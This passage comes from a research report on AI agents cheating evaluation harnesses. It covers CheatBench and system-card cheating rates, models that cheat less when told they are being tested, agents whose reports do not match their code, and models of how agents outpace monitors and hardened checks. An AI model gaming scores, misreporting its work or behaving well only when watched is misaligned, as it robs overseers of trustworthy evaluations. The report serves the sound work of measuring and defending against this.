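The column for mathematics matters most for research agents, and there even Opus 5.5 opened the planted archive in 62% of its runs.

The rates are high partly because of how the tasks are designed. In the photograph task, the checker accepts only a random location unrelated to the photograph. In a puzzle task, it rejects the correct count, and in a biology task it accepts only planted sequences. Honest work can't satisfy the checker in these tasks, although the agent can't know that at the start. CheatBench therefore measures roughly what an agent does when honest attempts keep failing, and an agent on easier tasks would have less reason to cheat.

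In a biology run, Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file in its next command.

Whether newer models cheat more than older ones depends on the developer. Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases on average and Opus 5.5 in about 11%, excluding sycophancy (shifting an estimate towards the user's opinion), which CheatBench scores differently. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than their current successors on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found, so greater skill at exploring a workspace explains only part of the increase. This fits AISI's finding that training matters more than capability.

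A short reminder greatly reduced cheating in some models. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut Astra's cheating rate from 47% to 3%, a far bigger change than any instruction had produced in METR's tests of o3. Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". But Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate rose slightly, from 75% to 80%, when it was told to solve the problem itself and submit its own work.

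Reminders are also weak because they reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Phan and colleagues avoided explicit bans in most tasks because a ban suggests that somebody may be checking. In the hacking tests that Kouremetis audited, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

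How often a model cheats can also depend on the agent software it runs in. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its developer's own agent software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative, while Astra's rate hardly changed. A model's average rate can therefore be far from the rate a team would see with its own software.

### Figures from developers

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports they release with new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results on tasks that no model can complete honestly.

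| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons. It also responded better to the instruction, which had made Opus 4.6 worse on the computer-use tasks. The improvement is modest. If Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 20% of the hardest research tasks, and 12.1% of those attempts worked, about 2.4% of its runs on those tasks would end in a false score.

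### When the agent knows it is being tested

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports running it on an unfinished Goodhart Labs benchmark that plants temptations to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never in most environments. The next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

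peralice then took an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one sentence at the start of the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, original instructions | Runs with a shortcut, sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. It doesn't forbid anything, so Fable 5.2 most likely behaves better when it believes somebody is testing it. It may instead take the sentence as a hint about what the user wants. Either explanation would make test results a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment.

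If the first explanation is right, the 34% may also be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the test in some runs without the added sentence. Suppose a model cheats in a share u of runs when it suspects nothing and in a share t when it recognises a test, and it recognises tests in a share r of runs. The evaluator then measures

measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × t

With u = 34% and t = 7%, the measured rate is 20.5% if the model recognises half the tests and 9.7% if it recognises 90% of them, while the rate in ordinary use stays at 34%. A model that only gets better at recognising tests will therefore seem to become more honest.

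Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that shape a choice in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

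CheatBench seems to show the opposite. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the others. But agents that explore more are more likely both to find the planted clue and to suspect a trap, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of suspicion. peralice's test measures that effect better because only the sentence changed. It also used a newer model, and an effect that was nearly absent in Fable 5.1 wouldn't have shown up in September.

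### Whether low rates can be trusted

Fable 5.2's low cheating rates are the kind of sudden improvement METR had warned about. A low rate is more convincing if it holds when evaluators change the agent software, remove reminders, and tell the agent that it is or isn't in a test. Opus 5.5's 11% rate on CheatBench hasn't passed all of these checks. Small samples add uncertainty. Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 20 creative-writing tasks, but a model that cheats 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

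Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on planted temptations shows only that an agent didn't take the particular opportunities on offer. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal Bench 4.0 with a flaw that nobody had planted, after raising the target score so that the agent couldn't reach it easily. The task was to speed up a program, and Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part that the harness measured and tuned its solution to the test data. In some of the planted environments, its descriptions of its solutions had also given slightly different numbers from those in its code. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

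If that is right, training has so far done more to reduce cheating when the temptation is obvious than when the opportunity is an ordinary flaw in scoring code, the kind that remains after hardening. Also, developers can prepare a harness before a new model exists, but how often the model tries to cheat depends on its own training, so evaluators can measure that only afterward.

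## At what level of capability do engineering defences stop being enough?

Nobody has measured the level of capability at which engineering defences stop being enough. The evidence consists of mathematical models, some built for other problems, and tests on existing agents.

Engineering defences are enough on their own if they keep false scores below the chosen limit ε even when the agent tries to cheat in every run. Developers can also reduce false scores by training agents to cheat less, but this definition does not rely on such training.

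### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether attackers or defenders gain when both invest more. They treat the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, and raise the two investments while keeping their ratio fixed. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, this growth favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

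The reason is coverage. A wall along half a border does little because invaders go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. Germany exploited such a gap when it invaded France in 1940, as the French fortifications didn't extend along the Belgian border.

A small calculation shows the same pattern for a harness. Suppose it has 10 holes, and the attacker and the defender each find any given hole with probability q, independently of each other. The defender repairs every hole it finds. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired hole is

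1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given hole (q) | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

If harnesses follow this pattern, better AI might at first make them easier to cheat and later make them safer, provided the defenders use it too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that, in cybersecurity, this result assumes companies actually invest in defence. Benchmark designers often stop investing in a benchmark once it is published, while the agents keep improving.

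Suppose the attacker becomes capable enough to find all 10 holes after the defender has finished searching. It then gets in unless the defender found every one. If the defender found each hole independently with a probability of 90%, the attacker gets in 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and at 99% it still gets in 9.6% of the time. If isolation had cut the number of holes from 10 to 2, the 65% would be 19%. A defender can therefore sometimes keep out even an unlimited attacker, but this depends on having few holes and a nearly complete search, and more money helps only if it reduces the number of holes or makes the search more complete.

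Searching for longer with the same model doesn't seem to make the search complete, since the gains on Terminal Bench had nearly stopped by the fifteenth round of hardening.

Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect the pattern in every conflict, and they doubt that it applies to missile defence, for example. The pattern also depends on the number of holes staying fixed, but every new task brings new ones.

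### When the attacker is more skilled

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is about amounts of investment. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked at differences in skill. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

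Guard's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

E_G and E_H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings at that game. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 91% of the time when it leads by 400 points. It needs a lead of about 800 points to hold the Houdini to a 1% success rate.

Engels and colleagues then compared each model's rating at the game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. They assume that skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, between a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor, a model is too weak to play. Above the ceiling, more ability doesn't help, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The researchers tested this assumption on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings roughly fit the pattern.

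Between the floor and the ceiling, the Guard's lead is

lead = a + (m_G − m_H) × g − m_H × G

where g is the Guard's general rating and G is how much higher the Houdini's is. The slopes m_G and m_H are the points each role gains at the game for one point of general rating, and a is a constant. Suppose the Houdini always stays one generation ahead, so that G is fixed. If m_H is larger than m_G, the lead shrinks as both models improve, and at some level it falls below the 800 points the Guard needs. If m_G is larger, the lead grows and there is no such level. Whether a critical level exists at all therefore depends on the kind of task.

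Engels and colleagues found that which side improved faster depended on the game. The Guard improved faster in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), in debates before a judge and in a simulated escape from an AI company. The Houdini improved faster in Backdoor Code, the game most like cheating a harness. In it, the Houdini plants a flaw that makes a program give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chooses, while still passing its original tests. The Guard reads the code for anything suspicious. However, stronger Houdinis did better only because their flawed programs worked more often. When the programs worked, they were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis.

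The study also covers a remedy in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Replacing the hardening model with each new generation is similar. Suppose the Guard leads by 400 points when both models have the same general rating, both slopes are 1, and the model to be overseen is 800 points stronger. Overseeing it in one step works 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step works 76% of the time, but all four must succeed, so the whole chain works 33% of the time. With eight steps, the chain works only 27% of the time. When the Houdini is ahead even at equal general ability, a single step is best, so smaller steps don't help where oversight is hardest.

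Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps, overseeing a model 400 points stronger would succeed in 9.4% of cases in the escape game, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates are far below the 99% that a limit of ε = 1% requires.

The estimates don't carry over directly to harnesses. They extrapolate straight lines fitted to early-2025 models that were prompted to play their roles. The planted flaws were also simple and often obvious to people. The largest difference is that a Guard has to judge each case as it comes, while a harness designer can spend weeks preparing a check and can change the rules. Isolation in effect lowers the ceiling on the attacker's performance. On the hardened KernelBench, neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had a successful blind attack, although their skill differs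 elsewhere. That is what one would expect if both had reached the ceiling.

### When the harness can't score everything

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some gaming is unavoidable at any level of capability. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure.

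In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort, B, among N qualities of its work, such as accuracy, speed and readability. The harness scores only K of them. The designer gives quality i a weight w_i, and the harness rewards a scored quality with weight r_i. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

λ × r_i + (1 − λ) × w_i for a scored quality

(1 − λ) × w_i for an unscored one

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent pursues the score rather than what the designer wants. It is close to what this report calls disposition.

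Wang and Huang assume that extra effort on any quality brings diminishing returns. They prove that if λ is above 0 and K is less than N, the agent puts too little effort into the unscored qualities. This happens because an unscored quality keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight and every scored one keeps more, so effort moves towards the scored ones.

The loss depends heavily on λ. Suppose two qualities matter equally but only one is scored, with r = w = 1, an effort budget of 100, and each quality equal to the square root of the effort put into it. The designer would want effort split evenly. With λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80 into the scored quality and 20 into the other, and the total value of its work is 5% lower than with an even split. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99 and 1, and the value is 23% lower.

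This proof covers neglect, where an agent satisfies an incomplete check without tampering. It doesn't show whether an agent can replace a clock or read a stored answer. It also compares the agent's work with the ideal, so it doesn't show that a given harness's scores are useless.

Wang and Huang's second result is about tools. Each new tool can interact with every earlier one, so the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, T:

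N ≥ T + α × T(T − 1) / 2

α is the share of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters. If α is one half, 10 tools create about 33 qualities and 100 tools create about 2,575. A designer who writes three checks per tool covers about 92% of the qualities with 10 tools and about 12% with 100.

The shrinking coverage follows from Wang and Huang's assumptions, but their proof doesn't establish their further conclusion that gaming gets worse without limit. The proof relies on the loss always growing as coverage falls. In their own model, however, an agent with no scored qualities divides its effort exactly as the designer wants, because only the weights (1 − λ) × w_i remain. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, scoring one quality out of 100 loses only 0.5% of the value, but the loss reaches 80% if that quality is rewarded as heavily as all 100 should be together. So the damage depends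 on how much reward is attached to a narrow score as well as on how narrow the score is.

Their formula implies that better coverage and a lower λ each make the other less valuable, although they describe the two as complements. If λ is 0, the agent does what the designer wants and better coverage adds nothing. If the harness scores every quality with the right weight, λ makes no difference. Training and hardening can therefore partly replace each other, as they can in the product of attempt rate, success rate and share undetected.

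Wang and Huang conjecture that there is a capability threshold, B*. Below it, the agent spends all its effort on the work, though unevenly. Above it, the agent also spends effort on making its output harder for the harness to assess, which in their account excludes editing the scoring code. They argue that honest effort brings diminishing returns, so a capable enough agent gains more from confusing the evaluator.

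In the two-quality example with λ = 0.5, one more unit of effort is worth 0.056 to the agent at a budget of 100, and this value falls as the budget grows. If a unit spent on confusing the harness were always worth 0.01, the agent would start doing so at a budget of 3,125. Hardening the harness enough to halve that gain would raise the threshold fourfold, to 12,500. Wang and Huang expect the gain to grow with capability, which would lower the threshold again. A single threshold also requires the curves for the value of effort and the gain from confusing the harness to cross only once, which they haven't shown in general.

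Experiments suggest that if B* exists, it can be very low. The 4-billion-parameter model that Wong and colleagues trained against a monitor learned to add explanations that made its cheating look harmless. Wang and Huang expect this behaviour from highly capable agents, but the small model learned it because the training rewarded it.

The critical level of capability depends on how thoroughly someone searched the harness for holes in one model, on how much more capable the agent is than its overseer in another, and on how well cheating is rewarded in the third. None of the three gives a number that would apply to every harness.

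### Candidate thresholds

One can still ask which abilities would make hardening much harder, and whether agents have them. The table lists five candidates.

| Candidate threshold | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The agent can infer the scoring code without seeing it | Partly |
| The agent outclasses the models that hardened the harness | Yes |
| The agent can break into the surrounding infrastructure | Yes, at least once |
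| No program can check the agent's results | Yes, for some research |
| The agent writes the harness itself | Partly |

An agent that could infer the scoring code would do as well without seeing it as with it. Opus 5 was far from that in October, when it broke the hardened harnesses much more often with the code than without it. Zhong and colleagues argue that a blind agent could in principle have thought of slowing down the reference program by considering how a speedup is calculated, though no agent did so in their blind attempts. Agents may not need to infer the whole program. Sol learned about hidden tests by making submissions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected details of the scorer from one another.

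Each new leading model is more capable than the models that hardened existing harnesses, so agents routinely cross this threshold, but defences don't seem to fail all at once when they do. Before hardening, Opus 5 could break 295 of the 310 tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested, given three blind attempts at each. After weaker models hardened the tasks, it failed all three attempts on 201 of those 295. That is a large improvement, but almost a third of the 295 could still be broken.

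The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break through the infrastructure around a harness. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a first for its models. The rating covers general hacking ability, so it doesn't show that Astra could escape a particular sandbox, but it does mean evaluators can no longer assume that ordinary network security is enough. AISI's infrastructure withstood an agent's attempt to reach it, so a harness can still hold at this level of capability.

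A model by Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives an idea of what survival requires. If an attack must get through n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks gets through all ten is about 0.1%. Keeping that chance the same against 5 million attacks takes only 17 more defences of the same quality. Lohn concludes that small improvements in defence can make up for exponential growth in the number of attacks.

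Greater skill raises p, the chance that an attack gets past a given defence. To keep the chance that any of five attacks succeeds to 0.1%, the defender needs about 39 defences if p is 80% and about 170 if it is 95%. Adding layers therefore works well against a large number of agents but poorly against much more capable ones.

Lohn also considers attackers that learn, so a defence stays broken for any attacker that has got past it. The defender has to catch each attacker before it gets past the last defence. With 15 defences that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is less than 5%. The calculation assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that defenders repair everything once they detect an attack. Both assumptions failed at OpenAI, whose agents shared their discoveries and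 whose staff let a suspicious test run continue.

Even before AI agents existed, programs couldn't check some results, including open-ended research and many safety claims. More capable agents don't change what a program can check, but developers give them longer and more open tasks, so a growing share of their work probably can't be checked automatically. Hardening does little for such tasks, and Zhong and colleagues say that some can be fixed only by redesigning the evaluation.

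AI systems already write parts of the harnesses that score other AI systems. The fixers in the hardening loop do this, and the maintainers of Terminal Bench have adopted an early version of that loop to look for exploits. In the hardening experiments, people chose the method and tested the outcome with separate attackers. Nobody seems to have tested the harder case, in which an agent writes the harness for its own work or its successor's. Such an agent would know its own tricks and could either report them or leave the harness open to them.

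If the definition of "enough" is applied strictly, the answer depends on the task. With ε = 1%, isolation and the hardening loop were enough against Opus 5's blind attacks on KernelBench, as far as 159 runs can show. They weren't enough on Terminal Bench or SETA. These results apply to one method with a cheap hardening model, and a stronger hardening model might do better.

### Three positions

Zhong and colleagues are the most optimistic. They expect models of the same generation to find much the same exploits, so they think the loop suits harnesses for those models, and for later models if somebody regularly updates the attacker.

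Hardening a harness with a weak model can fail, as it did in one version of the paper's KernelBench experiment. In that version, the attacker in the loop couldn't see the scoring code, and the tasks didn't share repairs. The harness cut the blind success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a relative of the hardening model, from 76% to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed at 61%, the same as with no defence. The two attackers were from about the same generation but different developers. Apparently the weak Gemini model had found its relative's exploits and missed Claude's.

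Letting the attacker read the code seems to solve much of this problem. When the attacker had that access, the June loop stopped both models on KernelBench. In October, hardening by a GPT model after isolation cut the blind success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal Bench by about 60% each, so being from the same model family as the hardener gave Sol no advantage. On SETA, the cut was 57% for Sol and 56% for Gemini but only 44% for Opus 5, the strongest attacker.

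AISI considers training the more fundamental fix. Wang and Huang's model supports this in one respect, because an agent with λ = 0 is safe even with a poor harness, including on tasks that no program can check. But evaluators then have to measure the agent's disposition, and Fable 5.2 behaved far better after being told in one sentence that it was in a benchmark. Developers who rely on training alone also have no protection if it fails in a way their tests don't reveal.

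Rogero takes the most pessimistic position in a review for MIRI, arguing that no known fix is robust to rising capability. This seems too strong for the narrowest tasks, such as formal proofs, where even a more capable agent can't get an invalid step past an isolated checker. For the looser tasks that make up most research, none of the available results contradicts Rogero, because they come from attackers of one period and the claim is about several generations of agents.

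### Freezing a harness

To measure directly when engineering defences stop being enough, researchers would freeze a hardened harness and attack it with every later model. Zeng and colleagues attacked a frozen harness, but only with models that already existed.

1. Harden a set of tasks, fix the date, and store the harness privately alongside the original version.
2. Whenever a leading model comes out, run the same number of blind and source-aware attacks on both versions.
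3. Run genuine attempts as well, to check that the harness still accepts honest work.
4. Run the tasks with no mention of cheating, to measure the attempt rate.
5. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, because an old judge may not recognise a new kind of exploit.

The harness has to stay private, so the one Zeng and colleagues plan to release would make a poor frozen test. Evaluators could keep one harness private and publish a similar one. Comparing attacks on the two would show how much publication helps attackers.

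The set should also include tasks that were too hard for the models available when it was built, with solutions written by people, because agents have the most reason to cheat on hard tasks.

Zeng and colleagues ran 306 attacks per condition on Terminal Bench. If the attacks were independent, zero successes in 306 would put the true success rate below about 1%. But successes cluster on a few tasks, so evaluators would need more tasks, not just more tries on each, to show that a harness meets a 1% limit.

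Under Engels and colleagues' formula, an attacker that gains 120 points against a fixed harness doubles its odds of success. Opus 5 had a blind success rate of 12.1% on the hardened Terminal Bench. If each new model gained 120 points, that rate would rise to about 22%, 36% and 52% over the next three models. A flat rate would instead suggest that few holes remain and that attackers have reached a ceiling. Testing three or four releases against one frozen harness would be enough to tell these cases apart.

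Repeating the exercise each year with a newly hardened harness would distinguish the three positions. Zhong and colleagues' view implies that old harnesses decay but each new one starts with a low attack success rate. If Rogero is right, each new harness would start with a higher rate than the last. AISI's view implies that the number of false scores in ordinary runs depends more on who trained the model than on the harness's age.

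Evaluators could start now by testing the hardened harnesses that Zhong and colleagues released in June against several stronger models that have come out since. The results would apply only to a published harness, but even a few months of data would be the first measurement of how a harness's defences weaken as models improve.

The test also needs models that are willing to attack. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of their escape game because it refused to play. If future models refuse an evaluator's request to cheat, each refusal would count as a failed attack and make the harness seem stronger than it is.
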